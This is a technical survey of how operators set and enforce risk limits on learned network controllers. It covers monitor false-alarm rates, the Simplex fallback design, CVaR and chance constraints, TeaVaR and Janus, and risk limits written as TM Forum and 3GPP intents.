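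Other statistical guarantees for learned controllers have similar weaknesses. The method in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) keeps risk below a target with high probability, but the guarantee is asymptotic, so it needs a sufficiently large dataset. According to the paper, a deployed policy's risk may exceed the target if the assumptions fail or users underestimate the estimation errors.

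### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a 1% false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when a network makes many decisions. A controller that makes one decision a minute in each of 1,000 cells makes 1.44 million decisions a day. At 1%, the monitor raises 14,400 false alarms a day, or one every six seconds.

Most alarms would then be false even if the monitor rarely missed a real problem. Suppose the model is out of scope in one decision in 10,000, or 144 a day, and the monitor catches 90% of those. It raises about 130 correct alarms and 14,400 false ones a day, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. No team could check them all, and engineers who tried would soon start ignoring them.

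An automatic handover does not need an engineer, but a false alarm still puts the fallback controller in charge unnecessarily. If the fallback runs for ten minutes after each alarm, false alarms alone keep it in charge about 10% of the time. For the energy controller, that could mean losing about a tenth of the savings.

Limiting false alarms to ten a day would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.0007%. A conformal threshold that strict needs at least 144,000 set-aside scores, because the smallest possible p-value with n scores is 1/(n + 1). A thousand cells produce that many in under two and a half hours, but scores from a single evening are far from exchangeable with those from the rest of the year.

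Waiting for three alarms in a row is easier. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about 1.4 times a day across the network (0.01³ × 1,440,000). But the cause of a false alarm is often still there a minute later. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of continuing into the next minute, three in a row would occur 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1,440,000 = 3,600 times a day. Waiting also delays every correct alarm by two minutes.

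Tuning the threshold on past data may not give the expected rate of false alarms either. In *MILD*, Hossain and Aljoby (2026) built a predictor that warns when an intent will soon fail, which is a related task. They smoothed its risk scores over time and tuned its thresholds for at most one false alarm a day. In testing, it warned of every failure, on average 89 to 111 minutes ahead depending on the service, but raised 3.9 false alarms a day. Most of these came from brief disturbances that looked like the start of a failure and then went away. The test used one small system with three intents and synthetic data, whereas an operator would have to run many such predictors.

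More intervention can also reduce average quality. *SafeLink-Agent* (2026), a system for video over Starlink satellites, adds a check that changes a learned controller's choice when that choice breaks a safety rule. The paper reports that, for one controller, a stricter check cut the share of sessions with severe problems from 12.3% to 11.0% but lowered the average quality score by about 0.9%. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much the operator cares about the worst sessions.

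### Simplex

A scope monitor estimates whether the model still deserves trust. The Simplex architecture, which comes from safety-critical control systems, avoids that question. It lets an unverified controller act for as long as a verified one could still rescue the system. It has three parts:

- an advanced controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can fully analyse;
- a simple safety controller, which engineers have verified;
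- a decision module, which chooses between them.

The engineers first work out the recoverable states, from which the safety controller can always prevent harm. Before each action by the advanced controller, the decision module checks whether the action would leave the system in a recoverable state, even in the worst case. If not, the safety controller acts instead. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one, whatever actions the advanced controller selects.

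Suppose the energy controller has switched off a cell and a neighbour is carrying its traffic. The neighbour becomes overloaded at 90% load. Its load rises by at most 4 percentage points a minute, the decision module checks it once a minute, and restarting the cell takes three minutes. If the module waits for the next check before restarting the cell, the cell will be back in four minutes, in which load could rise by 16 points. The module must therefore restart the cell whenever a check shows load above 74%.

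This guarantee depends on the 4-point limit. If a crowd leaving a stadium raises load by 10 points a minute, a restart that begins at 75% comes too late, because load would reach 105% before the cell was back in service. With Simplex, engineers don't need to understand the neural network, but they still have to know how fast the mobile network's state can change.

This is often the easier task. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) notes that engineers verify only the fallback controller and the switching condition, which are both small and deterministic. He considers this close to the only practical approach for learned controllers in radio networks, where a control cycle lasts between 10 milliseconds and a second. The length of the cycle also limits the choice of monitor. Value disagreement took 4 milliseconds in the streaming experiment, which is 40% of the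 shortest cycle.

Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, review later versions of Simplex, including one for neural networks and one for groups of controllers. They caution that Simplex does not transfer directly to telecom networks, where many controllers act on shared equipment over periods from milliseconds to hours. A safe decision may become unsafe within minutes if another controller switches off neighbouring equipment that it relied on. They propose recording the assumptions behind each decision and rechecking the decision when any of them changes. They have not yet tested this proposal in a network.

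### When the fallback does harm

A fallback controller can be wrong for the conditions that trigger it. Keeping every cell on is safe on a busy night, but during a power cut it drains the backup batteries. The established algorithms that Hè and colleagues use as references do well in different conditions, and none is best in all of them. Even in the streaming experiment, Pensieve beat the buffer-based rule in one of the mismatched cases that Rotman and colleagues illustrate, so switching to the rule there would have lowered quality. The fallback may also depend on the same faulty measurements as the main controller.

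An operator could keep several fallbacks and pick one to suit the situation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a robotics system that uses large language models to do this. This approach makes an unsuitable fallback less likely but adds another learned component that can fail outside its scope.

Switching can itself disrupt the service. If the score hovers around the threshold, control may pass back and forth every few minutes, with cells restarting and phones moving between them each time. Engineers can prevent much of this with two thresholds, for example by taking control from the model when the score exceeds 4 and returning it only after the score has stayed below 2 for an hour. Control can also shift gradually. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) blends a learned policy with a safe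 one, which avoids sudden changes that can destabilise learning. The method was tested on balancing a pole on a cart and flying a simulated drone. A cell cannot be half switched off, but an energy controller could reduce its power in steps or restart a few cells at a time.

### Recording the scope in a standard form

A monitor needs a description of a model's intended scope to compare with the live network. The 3GPP specification TS 28.105, published in Europe as ETSI's *Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025), defines three contexts for each model. A draft amendment, 3GPP's *Rel-19 CR TS 28.105 clarifications on the use of mLTrainingType attributes* (2026), reproduces the model's record and shows which entries are mandatory.

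| Entry | What it describes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| trainingContext | The conditions of the model's training | Mandatory once training is complete |
| expectedRunTimeContext | Where the operator expects to use the model | Mandatory, and can be changed later |
| runTimeContext | Where the model is in use now | Optional |

Software can read these entries and, in principle, raise an alarm when the current context differs from the other two. However, the current context is optional, so a supplier can leave it out, and the definitions of the three entries do not prescribe particular values. Other entries in the specification identify the equipment that will use a model and the sources of its data. They could reveal that a model trained on city cells is running in a village, but not that a concert is taking place in one of those city cells. To detect the concert, the record would also need the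 range of loads in the training data, and an operator would probably have to agree with its supplier to include it.

TS 28.105 also defines a confidence figure for each trained model, from 0 to 100%. The figure applies to data with the same distribution as the training data, so a high figure does not indicate how the model will perform outside its scope. An optional entry refers to performance measurements and thresholds that can trigger retraining. Monitoring performance in this way can detect changes even when the inputs still resemble the training data, but only after performance has dropped.

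An operator can also state how much performance degradation it will tolerate during reinforcement learning on a live network. Training may continue while degradation stays within that limit, and if it exceeds the limit, the training software can choose a fallback action. This is close to a risk limit, but it applies only during training, and it limits the amount of degradation without limiting its probability.

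## Putting numbers on the risk an action may carry

To check an action against a risk limit, a controller needs a formula that turns the action's possible outcomes and their probabilities into one number. Several such formulas exist, and the same action can pass under one and fail under another.

Suppose the night-time energy controller can choose between two actions. Action A saves 100 units of money but has a 1% chance of causing an outage that costs 2,000. Action B saves 60 and has no risk of an outage.

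### Expected loss and chance constraints

Let s be a scenario, meaning one way the night could go, and let p(s) be its probability. L(a, s) is the loss that action a causes in that scenario. The expected loss is the average over all scenarios, weighted by their probabilities:

E[L(a)] = Σ p(s) × L(a, s)

The sign Σ means a sum over all scenarios. For A, the expected loss is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 2,000 = 20. Subtracting this loss from A's saving leaves 80, compared with 60 for B, so a controller that maximises expected value picks A.

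A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad event:

Pr(L(a) > ℓ) ≤ ε

Here Pr stands for probability, ℓ is the largest loss the operator accepts, and ε is the highest acceptable probability of exceeding it. If the operator allows any outage cost (ℓ = 0) on at most 0.5% of nights (ε = 0.005), the constraint rules out A and leaves B. The operator then gives up an average of 20 units a night to avoid the outages.

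Bilal and colleagues give a language-model agent a risk budget, ε, which is the maximum allowed probability that a change to the network violates its requirements. The agent also has budgets for time, text and the number of tools it may call. If its estimated risk exceeds ε, the agent stops and reports why.

A chance constraint does not limit how far the loss exceeds ℓ. Suppose action C saves 100 and has a 0.4% chance of an outage costing 50,000. It meets the 0.5% limit that A fails, although its expected loss of 200 is twice what it saves.

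### The average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for the size of rare losses. It builds on value at risk (VaR), which for a level β is the smallest loss that the action stays at or below with probability at least β. At β = 95%, A has a VaR of zero, because 99% of nights pass without an outage.

CVaR is the average loss in the worst 1 − β of cases. For A, the worst 5% of nights consist of the 1% with an outage and another 4% without one, so the CVaR is (0.01 × 2,000 + 0.04 × 0) / 0.05 = 400. Software usually calculates it with an equivalent formula:

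CVaR(a) = the minimum over α of [ α + Σ p(s) × max(0, L(a, s) − α) / (1 − β) ]

The software tries different thresholds α. To each one it adds the average excess over that threshold, divided by 1 − β, and it keeps the smallest total. For A, the smallest total is at α = 0, where the formula again gives 20 / 0.05 = 400.

| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving | 100 | 60 | 100 |
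| Chance of an outage | 1% | 0 | 0.4% |
| Expected loss | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| Saving minus expected loss | 80 | 60 | −100 |
| Within a 0.5% limit on outages? | No | Yes | Yes |
| CVaR at 95% | 400 | 0 | 4,000 |
| CVaR at 99% | 2,000 | 0 | 20,000 |

Whether an operator permits an action depends on both the CVaR limit and the confidence level. With a limit of 500, the operator permits action A at the 95% level but forbids it at 99%.

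The exact definition of CVaR also matters. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it for network delay as the average of all values at or above the VaR. That works for delay, which varies smoothly. But for action A, the VaR at 95% is zero and every night is at or above zero, so this definition gives the ordinary average of 20, which barely reflects the rare outage. The book's example shows why operators want a tail measure. A controller rewarded for average throughput sends more traffic over a cheap internet link, whereas one whose reward accounts for traffic classes keeps high-priority traffic on the reliable link.

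Developers can also build CVaR into training. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) trains controllers to respond to attacks and gives the worst episodes more weight, because one catastrophic episode may outweigh many successful ones.

### From one night to a year

All of these limits apply to a single action, but the controller acts every night. If an action causes an outage with probability p and the nights are independent, the probability of at least one outage in n nights is

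1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over a year, the probability that A causes at least one outage is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97%, and the operator can expect between three and four outages. A still has the higher expected value over the year, at 29,200 units compared with 21,900 for the alternative.

An action taken every night at the 0.5% risk limit would have an 84% chance of causing at least one outage in a year. Keeping the yearly probability at 5% would require a nightly limit of about 0.014%, or one outage in 7,100 nights.

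This result depends heavily on independence. Suppose the 1% is instead the chance that the controller's software has a fault, which causes an outage every night until someone corrects it. The chance of at least one outage in the year is then only 1%, but if the fault goes uncorrected all year, there will be 365 outages. The expected number is 3.65 in both cases.

Operators already use a cumulative limit of this kind when they promise availability. If g is the promised share of time in service and T is the length of the period, the downtime budget is

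D = (1 − g) × T

A year has 525,600 minutes, so a target of 99.9% allows almost nine hours of downtime, 99.99% allows 52.6 minutes and 99.999% allows 5.3 minutes.

Suppose each outage from action A lasts 20 minutes. A then uses an average of 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 minutes of the budget per night, and based on that average, a 99.99% target allows it on 262 nights a year. But a third outage would exceed the budget, and the chance of three or more in 262 nights is nearly one half. To keep that chance below 5%, the controller could use A on only 82 nights. Meeting the budget on average therefore gives weak protection when a few large events use most of it.

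A controller can update the remaining budget after each outage, and several controllers on one network have to share it. If the budget resets on a fixed date, a controller with 40 unused minutes in late December could allow actions that it would have rejected as too risky in June. A budget that covers the last 365 days avoids this.

### TeaVaR

Wide-area networks link data centres across countries and continents. Their operators leave much of the capacity idle so that traffic can move to other links when one fails. *TeaVaR* (Bogle, Bhatia and colleagues, 2019) uses CVaR to divide traffic among routes according to a stated availability target.

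The thesis *A Fundamental Approach for Providing Service-Level Guarantees for Wide-Area Networks* (Bogle, 2019) explains the idea with three links between two sites, each able to carry 10 gigabits per second. An earlier method, FFC, guarantees service as long as no more than a chosen number of links fail. With that number set to two, FFC admits only 10 gigabits per second, because a single link may have to carry everything. If two of the links each fail with probability 1 in 1,000 and the third with probability 1 in 10, using only the two reliable links delivers 20 gigabits per second 99.8% of the time.

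Planning for a fixed number of failures can also protect against an unlikely combination of failures while leaving a likelier one uncovered. If failures are independent, three links with 99% availability are all down at once with probability one in a million, while two links with 99.999% availability are both down with probability one in ten billion. FFC set to two failures covers the second case but not the first.

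TeaVaR starts with a list of failure scenarios and their probabilities. For each scenario, it calculates the fraction of demand between each pair of sites that the network fails to deliver. The loss for the whole network is the fraction for the worst-served pair, which prevents the optimiser from neglecting one customer to serve the others. TeaVaR then finds the division of traffic that minimises CVaR while keeping every link within its capacity. If the resulting VaR is 8% at the 99.9% level, each pair may send 92% of its demand, which the network can carry with a probability of at least 99.9%.

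The number of scenarios grows exponentially with the size of the network. TeaVaR leaves out scenarios below a cut-off probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 and counts them together as a total loss, which keeps the estimate cautious. Leaving them out reduced the computation time from minutes to tens of seconds.

In simulations of four networks, TeaVaR supported up to twice as much traffic as other methods at the same availability. On a large North American cloud provider's network, it could serve 3.4 times the original demand, compared with 2.6 times for the next best method. Bogle also compared the share of demand each method guaranteed, averaged over three networks. At 99.9% availability, TeaVaR guaranteed every pair of sites 92.5% of its demand. FFC, set to protect against one failure, guaranteed 88.3% on average but only 4.6% to the worst-served pair, although an iterative version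 of FFC can avoid such low guarantees.

*FloMore* (2021) later argued that CVaR is a conservative substitute for the percentile that a customer's contract specifies, and that TeaVaR evaluates whole scenarios even though each customer cares only about its own traffic. For example, if two customers each lose service in a different scenario, and each scenario has a 1% probability, both get 99% availability. A measure based on the worst-served customer in each scenario gives 98%, because one or the other is without service 2% of the time. FloMore optimises each flow's own percentile, which makes the computation harder.

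Chandra and Tawarmalani (2025), in *Minimizing risk measures with applications in network traffic engineering*, propose measuring risk as the average loss between two chosen percentiles. VaR and CVaR are special cases of this measure. An operator could use it to leave out the most extreme scenarios, whose probabilities are the least reliable, but would then have no protection against them.

*NeuroRisk* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that these methods all sort the scenarios by loss and then select some of them. FFC uses only the worst one, TeaVaR the worst few per cent, and FloMore a single percentile for each flow. In a two-source example, a routing plan that relies on direct but failure-prone paths does better when nothing fails, which is 79% of the time. A plan with more backup does slightly better in the worst scenario, with an average of 72.7% of demand undelivered against 73.3%.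 Which plan is better therefore depends on the scenarios the operator chooses. NeuroRisk replaces the exact calculation with a neural network that is 100 to 100,000 times faster and comes close to the best solution. Its design guarantees that no plan exceeds a link's capacity, but not that the plan has the lowest risk.

### Janus

Upgrading a data centre's switches takes some of them out of service, which leaves less capacity to absorb a failure or a surge in traffic. *Risk based Planning of Network Changes in Evolving Data Centers* (Alipourfard, Gao and colleagues, 2019) cites a report from Google that 68% of failures occurred during network changes. As a precaution, operators usually upgrade the switches in equal groups to keep as much capacity as possible at every step. The paper's system, Janus, looks for the sequence of steps with the lowest expected cost.

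An operator gives Janus a deadline, a list of risks with their probabilities and a function that converts harm into money. Janus simulates traffic under many conditions and measures the share of rack pairs that lose data. It converts that share into a cost, modelled on the refunds that cloud providers pay, and adds up the costs of all the steps in the plan. After each step, it recalculates the rest of the plan using current traffic.

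In simulations of data centres with up to 2,400 switches, using traffic patterns from Facebook and Google, Janus's plans cost 33% to 71% as much as those of the capacity-based method. With the busiest links at 85% of capacity, they cost 52% as much. A version that fixed its plan in advance cost 90% as much, so most of the gain came from adapting to traffic during the change. Janus's advantage shrank as switches failed more often, and at a failure rate of 5% per step its plans cost 85% as much.

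Janus depends heavily on its cost function. In one of the paper's examples, upgrading any of three switches alone affects 0.1% of rack pairs, and upgrading all three together affects 4%. Under one refund schedule, upgrading the switches separately costs 10 units each, or 30 in total, while upgrading them together costs 25. Between these two plans, Janus would choose the joint upgrade, which disrupts 40 times as many rack pairs at once. That may be the right choice for limiting refunds, but refunds do not cover everything a customer loses. Alipourfard and colleagues acknowledge that some costs, such as customers leaving after an outage, are hard to measure, and argue that a best guess still improves the plan.

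Planning by risk also has to work on less regular networks. Janus saves time by treating interchangeable switches as a block, but in complex data centres such blocks contain few switches. *Klotski* (2023) merges neighbouring blocks to keep the search manageable.

### Hard limits or utility functions

Janus assigns harm a numerical penalty that can be weighed against an action's benefits, while a chance constraint forbids any action whose probability of harm exceeds a set limit, regardless of its benefits. Operators and researchers disagree about which is better for an autonomous network.

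Some people want the operator to supply a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. Ericsson's *Intent-driven networks is a key step in the journey to autonomous networks* argues that compliance with a threshold is mostly binary. If the limit on delay is 50 milliseconds, 51 and 500 both break it, and the limit gives the network no basis for choosing between them. With a utility function, the network can calculate whether improving one service outweighs the harm to another, even in situations no rule covers. This matters most when every option breaks the limit. During a storm, leaving a cell on may drain its battery and switching it off may cut off callers, and a hard limit that forbids both does not help the controller choose.

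Hard limits also imply a price for the failures they guard against, whether or not the operator has worked it out. Choosing B over A gives up a saving of 40 to avoid a 1% chance of an outage, which makes sense only if the outage costs at least 4,000. A second limit elsewhere in the network might imply a price of 100 for a similar outage. The operator would then be spending heavily to prevent outages in one place while neglecting protection in another. A utility function would expose the inconsistency.

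A large enough gain can justify any finite price, which is the first argument for hard limits. At a price of 5,000 per outage, the controller rejects A, but if energy prices rise and A saves 200 instead of 100 while B still saves 60, it accepts A again. The outage is still just as serious for a caller who needs an ambulance. Ericsson's radio scheduler maximises total utility across services, so small gains for many video viewers could in principle outweigh a serious loss for one remotely driven car, unless the operator has weighted the car heavily enough.

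A utility function also makes safety depend on more estimates. An overestimated saving can justify an action that a chance constraint would forbid regardless of the saving, and the optimiser's curse makes such overestimates likely. Some hard limits, such as a rule that 75% of capacity must stay in service, don't need probabilities. Alipourfard and colleagues concede that without information about failures and traffic, preserving capacity is the best protection against the worst case.

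Learned controllers use both approaches. *A DRL-Driven Optimization of RAN Slice Resource Partitioning for V2X SLA Compliance* (2026) describes a controller that divides radio capacity among slices, two of them for connected vehicles. When either vehicle slice misses its SLA, the controller's reward includes a penalty that depends on how severe the violation is. *SliceFed* (2026) instead builds on constrained reinforcement learning, in which the controller maximises its reward subject to separate limits. In the standard version of that method, the limits apply to averages, so a controller can satisfy them and still perform very badly on some nights.

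An operator can combine the two approaches by setting hard limits on harm that no benefit would justify, such as the loss of emergency calls, and letting a utility function choose among the remaining actions. It also needs a rule for when no action satisfies the limits, such as taking the least harmful one and calling an engineer. This combination seems better than either approach alone, but it still depends on knowing how likely the harm is.

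### Failures too rare to count

Suppose the controller has used an action on n nights without an outage. If the true probability of an outage is p and the nights are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 30 nights without an outage, the operator can only rule out outage probabilities above about 10%. Showing that an action meets the 0.5% limit takes about 600 such nights, or 20 months. Showing that it meets the nightly limit of 0.014%, which keeps the yearly probability at 5%, would take 58 years. A single outage in n nights raises the upper bound on the probability from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The record cannot show that the action is safe, even though the true probability may be zero.

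CVaR has the same problem. In 100 nights of action A, there is a 37% chance of no outage, in which case the estimated CVaR is zero at every level.

For TeaVaR, Bogle had a year of records showing whether each link was up or down in each of 35,040 15-minute periods. For a link that never failed, the upper bound on its failure probability is about 1 in 11,700 per period. Bogle's own estimate uses the average time between failures, so it gives no figure for such a link. For a link that failed once, a 95% confidence interval runs from about a fortieth of the observed rate to more than five times that rate. When Bogle tested TeaVaR with random errors of up to 20% in the probabilities, throughput changed by 6.7%. This suggests that TeaVaR tolerates small errors, but a year of data can leave much larger ones.

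Operators can collect more trials by pooling districts. A hundred districts produce 600 nights of data in six days, but they all run the same software, and it's possible that none of them had a concert that week. The 3/n bound assumes independent trials under the conditions in which the controller will operate, so these 600 nights are much weaker evidence than 600 nights spread over two years.

Another method, used in TeaVaR, is to calculate the probability of a rare event from the probabilities of more common ones. If two links each fail with probability 1 in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail together with probability 1 in a million. If they also share a cable duct that someone digs through with probability 1 in 10,000, they fail together about 100 times as often. TeaVaR can include such shared causes, but only those the operator knows about.

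Simulation can provide as many trials as the operator wants, and engineers can make rare conditions occur more often in it. Suppose they simulate thousands of event nights and find that an action causes an outage on half of them, compared with 0.1% of ordinary nights. If 1% of real nights have an event, the overall probability that the action causes an outage is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.6%. If 2% do, it is about 1.1%. The simulation reduces the uncertainty about what happens on event nights, but the overall probability still depends on how often those nights occur, and the estimate depends on how accurate the simulator is.

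Researchers are also trying to predict the harm of individual actions directly. In *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*, Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026) replayed repairs in an emulated data-centre network to work out the exact effect of each action by an AI agent. Across ten agent models, predictors that used signals from inside the agent forecast harm more reliably than a predictor limited to what an outside observer could see. The team wants to use such forecasts to make agents refrain from risky actions. Enforcing a 0.5% limit would also require the forecasts to be calibrated, meaning that about one in 200 actions given a 0.5% chance of harm actually causes it. Checking that for rare outages again takes hundreds of trials.

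## Writing a risk limit as an intent

Once an operator has chosen a measure and a limit, such as a 0.5% chance of an outage per night, it must give them to the controller in a form the software can process. Developers have traditionally written such choices into the code as policies. In 2020 a team at Ericsson proposed that operators state them as intents instead.

### Ericsson's proposal

*Cognitive processes for adaptive intent-based networking* (Niemöller, Mokrushin and colleagues, 2020) describes an autonomous system that takes only actions that serve an intent. Operators of such a system have to write down every goal, including those that human staff treat as common sense, such as not restarting the core network at noon to save a little electricity.

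Most intents describe a service, such as the speed promised to a customer. Niemöller and colleagues add strategic and behavioural intents, which guide the system whatever service it is running. For example, an operator could set a minimum security level for every service that does not specify its own. A risk-management intent would state how the system should balance the risk of degrading a service against the potential gain, since a risky action sometimes earns a higher margin. An escalation intent would state when the system must ask a person to decide.

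Their prototype has a step where both intents would apply. Some software components propose actions and others predict the results. The team tested it on the deployment of a network function with strict targets for delay and throughput. The predictor was a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each state an action could lead to. The system weighs the gain from each proposal against its risk and the uncertainty of the models. If the risk or uncertainty is too high, the system shows a technician the proposals and predictions and asks for approval. The operator sets that threshold in an intent and can relax it as trust in the system grows.

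The team reports that the deployment ran without human intervention, but gives no figures for how accurate the predicted risks were. The article explains the purpose of a risk-management intent but does not write one out.

An intent is easier to keep than a policy in the code when an operator replaces its equipment. Expectations come from contracts and business strategy, so new equipment doesn't change them. A threshold written into one supplier's software is lost when that software is replaced, but the operator can reuse an intent in the next system if the intent avoids details specific to the old one.

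### What a limit can bound

"Balancing risk and gain" can mean several different requirements. The table gives an example of each for the night-time energy controller, with invented figures.

| What the limit bounds | Example | What the software needs |
|---|---|---|
| A service outcome | At most a 0.5% chance per night that too many users get slow connections | The probability of each outcome |
| A side effect | Load in neighbouring cells stays at or below 85% | A forecast of the action's effect on other cells |
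| Reach | One action moves at most 2,000 phones | A count of phones |
| The model's uncertainty | The controller acts only in states similar to its training data | A score from a scope monitor |
| Accumulated harm | At most 52 minutes of outages in any 365 days | A record of past outages |

These limits differ greatly in how much they depend on the controller's model. The limit on slow connections is reliable only if the estimated probability is accurate, which can take hundreds of nights to check. The software can enforce the limit on phones moved even if its forecasts are badly wrong. If the controller estimates a 0.1% chance of an outage and the true chance is 5%, one action still moves no more than 2,000 phones, although a chain reaction could affect more.

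A limit based on counts treats 2,000 phones around a hospital the same as 2,000 in a suburb at night. A yearly budget of outage minutes makes the controller more careful about its first outage only if the controller also forecasts how many minutes each action will use. An operator will probably need several limits, so that one still holds when an estimate behind another is wrong.

### How the TM Forum ontology builds an intent

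An ontology is a vocabulary that defines kinds of things and the relations between them, in a form that software can process. TM Forum approved version 3.6.0 of its Intent Ontology in August 2024 (TM Forum, 2024). In *TIO-SHACL*, Martins, Mokrushin and Orlic (2026) count 15 modules in the ontology, with 87 classes, 109 properties and 72 functions. Intents in this vocabulary use RDF, a web standard that breaks information into statements, each with a subject, a property and a value.

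An intent contains expectations, which state what the operator requires. A target identifies the thing an expectation is about, and most expectations contain conditions, which are tests that come out true or false. In an example from Martins and colleagues, the target selects a video service. A delivery expectation requires the network to provide the service, and a property expectation contains the condition that its latest measured throughput is at least 320 kilobits per second. The function `allOf` joins the two expectations, so the network has to meet both. With `anyOf`, meeting either would be enough. Reporting expectations cover the information that the operator wants back.

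A limit on the chance of slow connections can follow the same pattern:

```
ex:slowNightChance a met:Metric ;
    rdfs:range quan:Quantity .

ex:RiskCondition a log:Condition ;
    quan:atMost ( [ met:lastValue ( ex:slowNightChance ) ]
                  "0.5%"^^quan:quantity ) .

ex:RiskExpectation a icm:PropertyExpectation ;
    icm:target ex:NorthDistrict ;
    log:allOf ( ex:RiskCondition ) .
```

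The condition requires the latest value of `slowNightChance` to be at most 0.5%. Names that start with `ex:` are invented for this example, and the others come from TM Forum or from web standards. The standard vocabulary supplies the comparison, the target and the structure, but not the quantity that the operator wants to limit. The operator and its supplier still have to agree on what counts as a slow night and how to calculate its probability. The function `lastValue` retrieves the most recent observation of a metric, but nobody can observe a probability, so the software would be treating a model's estimate as a measurement.

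The ontology has an extension module for utility, which lets an intent include a utility function, and another for guarantees that the network will fulfil an intent. A required probability would fit better in the guarantee module than among ordinary conditions, because it describes how sure the operator wants to be that the network will meet its targets. There would still need to be an agreed method for estimating that probability.

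Utility functions also appear in ETSI's *Intent driven management services for mobile networks* (2026), the European edition of the 3GPP specification TS 28.312. ETSI describes four components: the variables, their weights, a mathematical function and the result. These don't determine how to score an action whose outcome is uncertain. Suppose that under one plan users get an average of 12 megabits per second on 99 nights in 100 and nothing on the other because of an outage. The operator's function gives 100 points for any average speed of 10 or more and subtracts 5,000 for an outage. The average over all nights is 11.88 megabits per second, which scores 100. If the software instead scores each outcome and then averages the scores, the result is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 5,000 = 49. A safe plan that always delivers 10.5 megabits per second scores 100 by both methods. Software that scores the average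 forecast would rate the two plans equally, so an operator that wants the safe one has to specify that the software scores outcomes before averaging.

### A security intent with a limit on side effects

A worked example of a limit in TM Forum's vocabulary comes from network security. Abdelrazek, Ertas and Silva (2026) present version 4.0.0 of TR292I, a security extension they designed for TM Forum, in *A Standardized Ontology for Intent-Based Security Management in Autonomous Networks*. The previous main version, *TR292I Security Ontology v3.7.0* (TM Forum), already focused on how to express a security intent. In version 4.0.0, each countermeasure has entries for the resource it affects and the size of the effect, so the intent management function can compare side effects with a limit before it acts.

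In the example, a network slice serves industrial drones, and an attacker floods the base station with signalling messages. The operator's intent requires the network to stop any such threat within 50 milliseconds while adding no more than 20 milliseconds of delay. Two countermeasures are available: deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of the messages, and throttling, which limits how many requests the base station accepts.

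| Countermeasure | Time to stop the attack | Added delay | Meets both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep packet inspection | 10 ms | 35 ms | No |
| Throttling | 30 ms | 15 ms | Yes |

Let T(c) be the time that countermeasure c needs, I(c, r) its effect on resource r, and V(r) the largest effect the operator accepts. The intent management function chooses the countermeasure with the smallest T(c), subject to

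T(c) ≤ 50 ms, and I(c, r) ≤ V(r) for every resource r

Without the limit on added delay, this rule would choose packet inspection because it stops the attack fastest. The limit changes the choice to throttling.

Abdelrazek and colleagues worked through this example only on paper, not on a testbed. It shows that the vocabulary can express such a trade-off, but it is not evidence that the countermeasures would take 30 milliseconds or add 15 in a real attack.

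The 50-millisecond requirement covers any active threat, but its measure is also weaker because it uses the mean time to mitigate. If half of all attacks took 10 milliseconds to stop and the other half took 80, the mean would be 45, within the limit, even though half the attacks exceeded it. Added delay has a similar problem because each countermeasure has a single fixed figure. If the delay from throttling were normally distributed around 15 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 4, it would exceed 20 about 11% of the time.

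The limit also applies to each countermeasure separately, so two that each add 15 milliseconds would both pass, even though together they could add 30. The intent limits only one side effect, delay, so throttling could turn away legitimate requests from the drones without violating the intent.

Throttling meets both requirements, although the paper calls them conflicting, so the example doesn't cover the harder case where no countermeasure meets both. If packet inspection were the only countermeasure available, the rule would select nothing, and the attack would continue unless the operator had specified a fallback. Abdelrazek and colleagues leave resolving conflicts between intents from different domains to future work. They also warn that a query over a very large network could take several milliseconds, which may be too slow against a fast attack.

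### Energy saving in 3GPP's TS 28.312

3GPP builds intents from similar parts but uses the word "target" differently. For TM Forum, the target is the thing a requirement applies to. TS 28.312 calls that thing the object and uses "target" for the required value, such as a delay below 20 milliseconds. An annex to an earlier draft, 3GPP's *Intent driven management services for mobile networks* (2023), maps the two models of an expectation to each other.

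A 3GPP target has a name, a comparison and a value. A context has the same three parts, but it describes the circumstances in which the target applies. ETSI explains that authors have to keep the two separate because software could treat a context entered as a target as a second goal. Suppose an operator wants fewer than 2% of radio links to fail when load is above 50%. If the author enters the load as a target, the software could try to keep load above 50%.

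TS 28.312 includes an intent for saving energy in the radio network. The operator can set a maximum energy consumption or a required reduction, together with targets for users' speed and delay. The user targets matter because, as ETSI points out, software asked only to use 20% less energy could do so by reducing coverage or the number of users. The operator can also restrict energy saving to certain hours, such as 1:00 to 5:00, or to times when load is below 50%. Separate speed targets can be scheduled for an event such as a concert, but only if someone tells the system about the event.

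The fields for an intent, an expectation, a target and a context do not include a probability. Some of the specification's measures are percentages, such as 99.99% availability (a share of time) and "5% of phones below 5 megabits per second" (a share of phones). These describe the quality of the service but do not limit the chance that the controller's next action will damage it. An intent that the network has met can later change to the state "degraded", but only after the damage has happened.

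If the software finds several ways to fulfil an intent, it can list them with their expected side effects and ask whoever submitted the intent to choose. ETSI has not yet decided how the software should report these effects, but it rules out reporting effects on intents that somebody else submitted, because one customer should not learn about another's requirements. A customer could therefore unknowingly choose the option that does the most harm to another customer. Only a party that can see all the services on the network, normally the operator, can set a useful limit on such harm.

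### Pod Disruption Budgets

Data centres already use a declarative limit on automated disruption that needs no probabilities. Kubernetes is widely used software that runs applications across many servers, including core functions of some mobile networks. It groups an application's containers into pods, and important applications usually run as several identical pods. The limit, called a Pod Disruption Budget, specifies which pods it covers and either the minimum that must stay available or the maximum that may be unavailable, as a number or a percentage.

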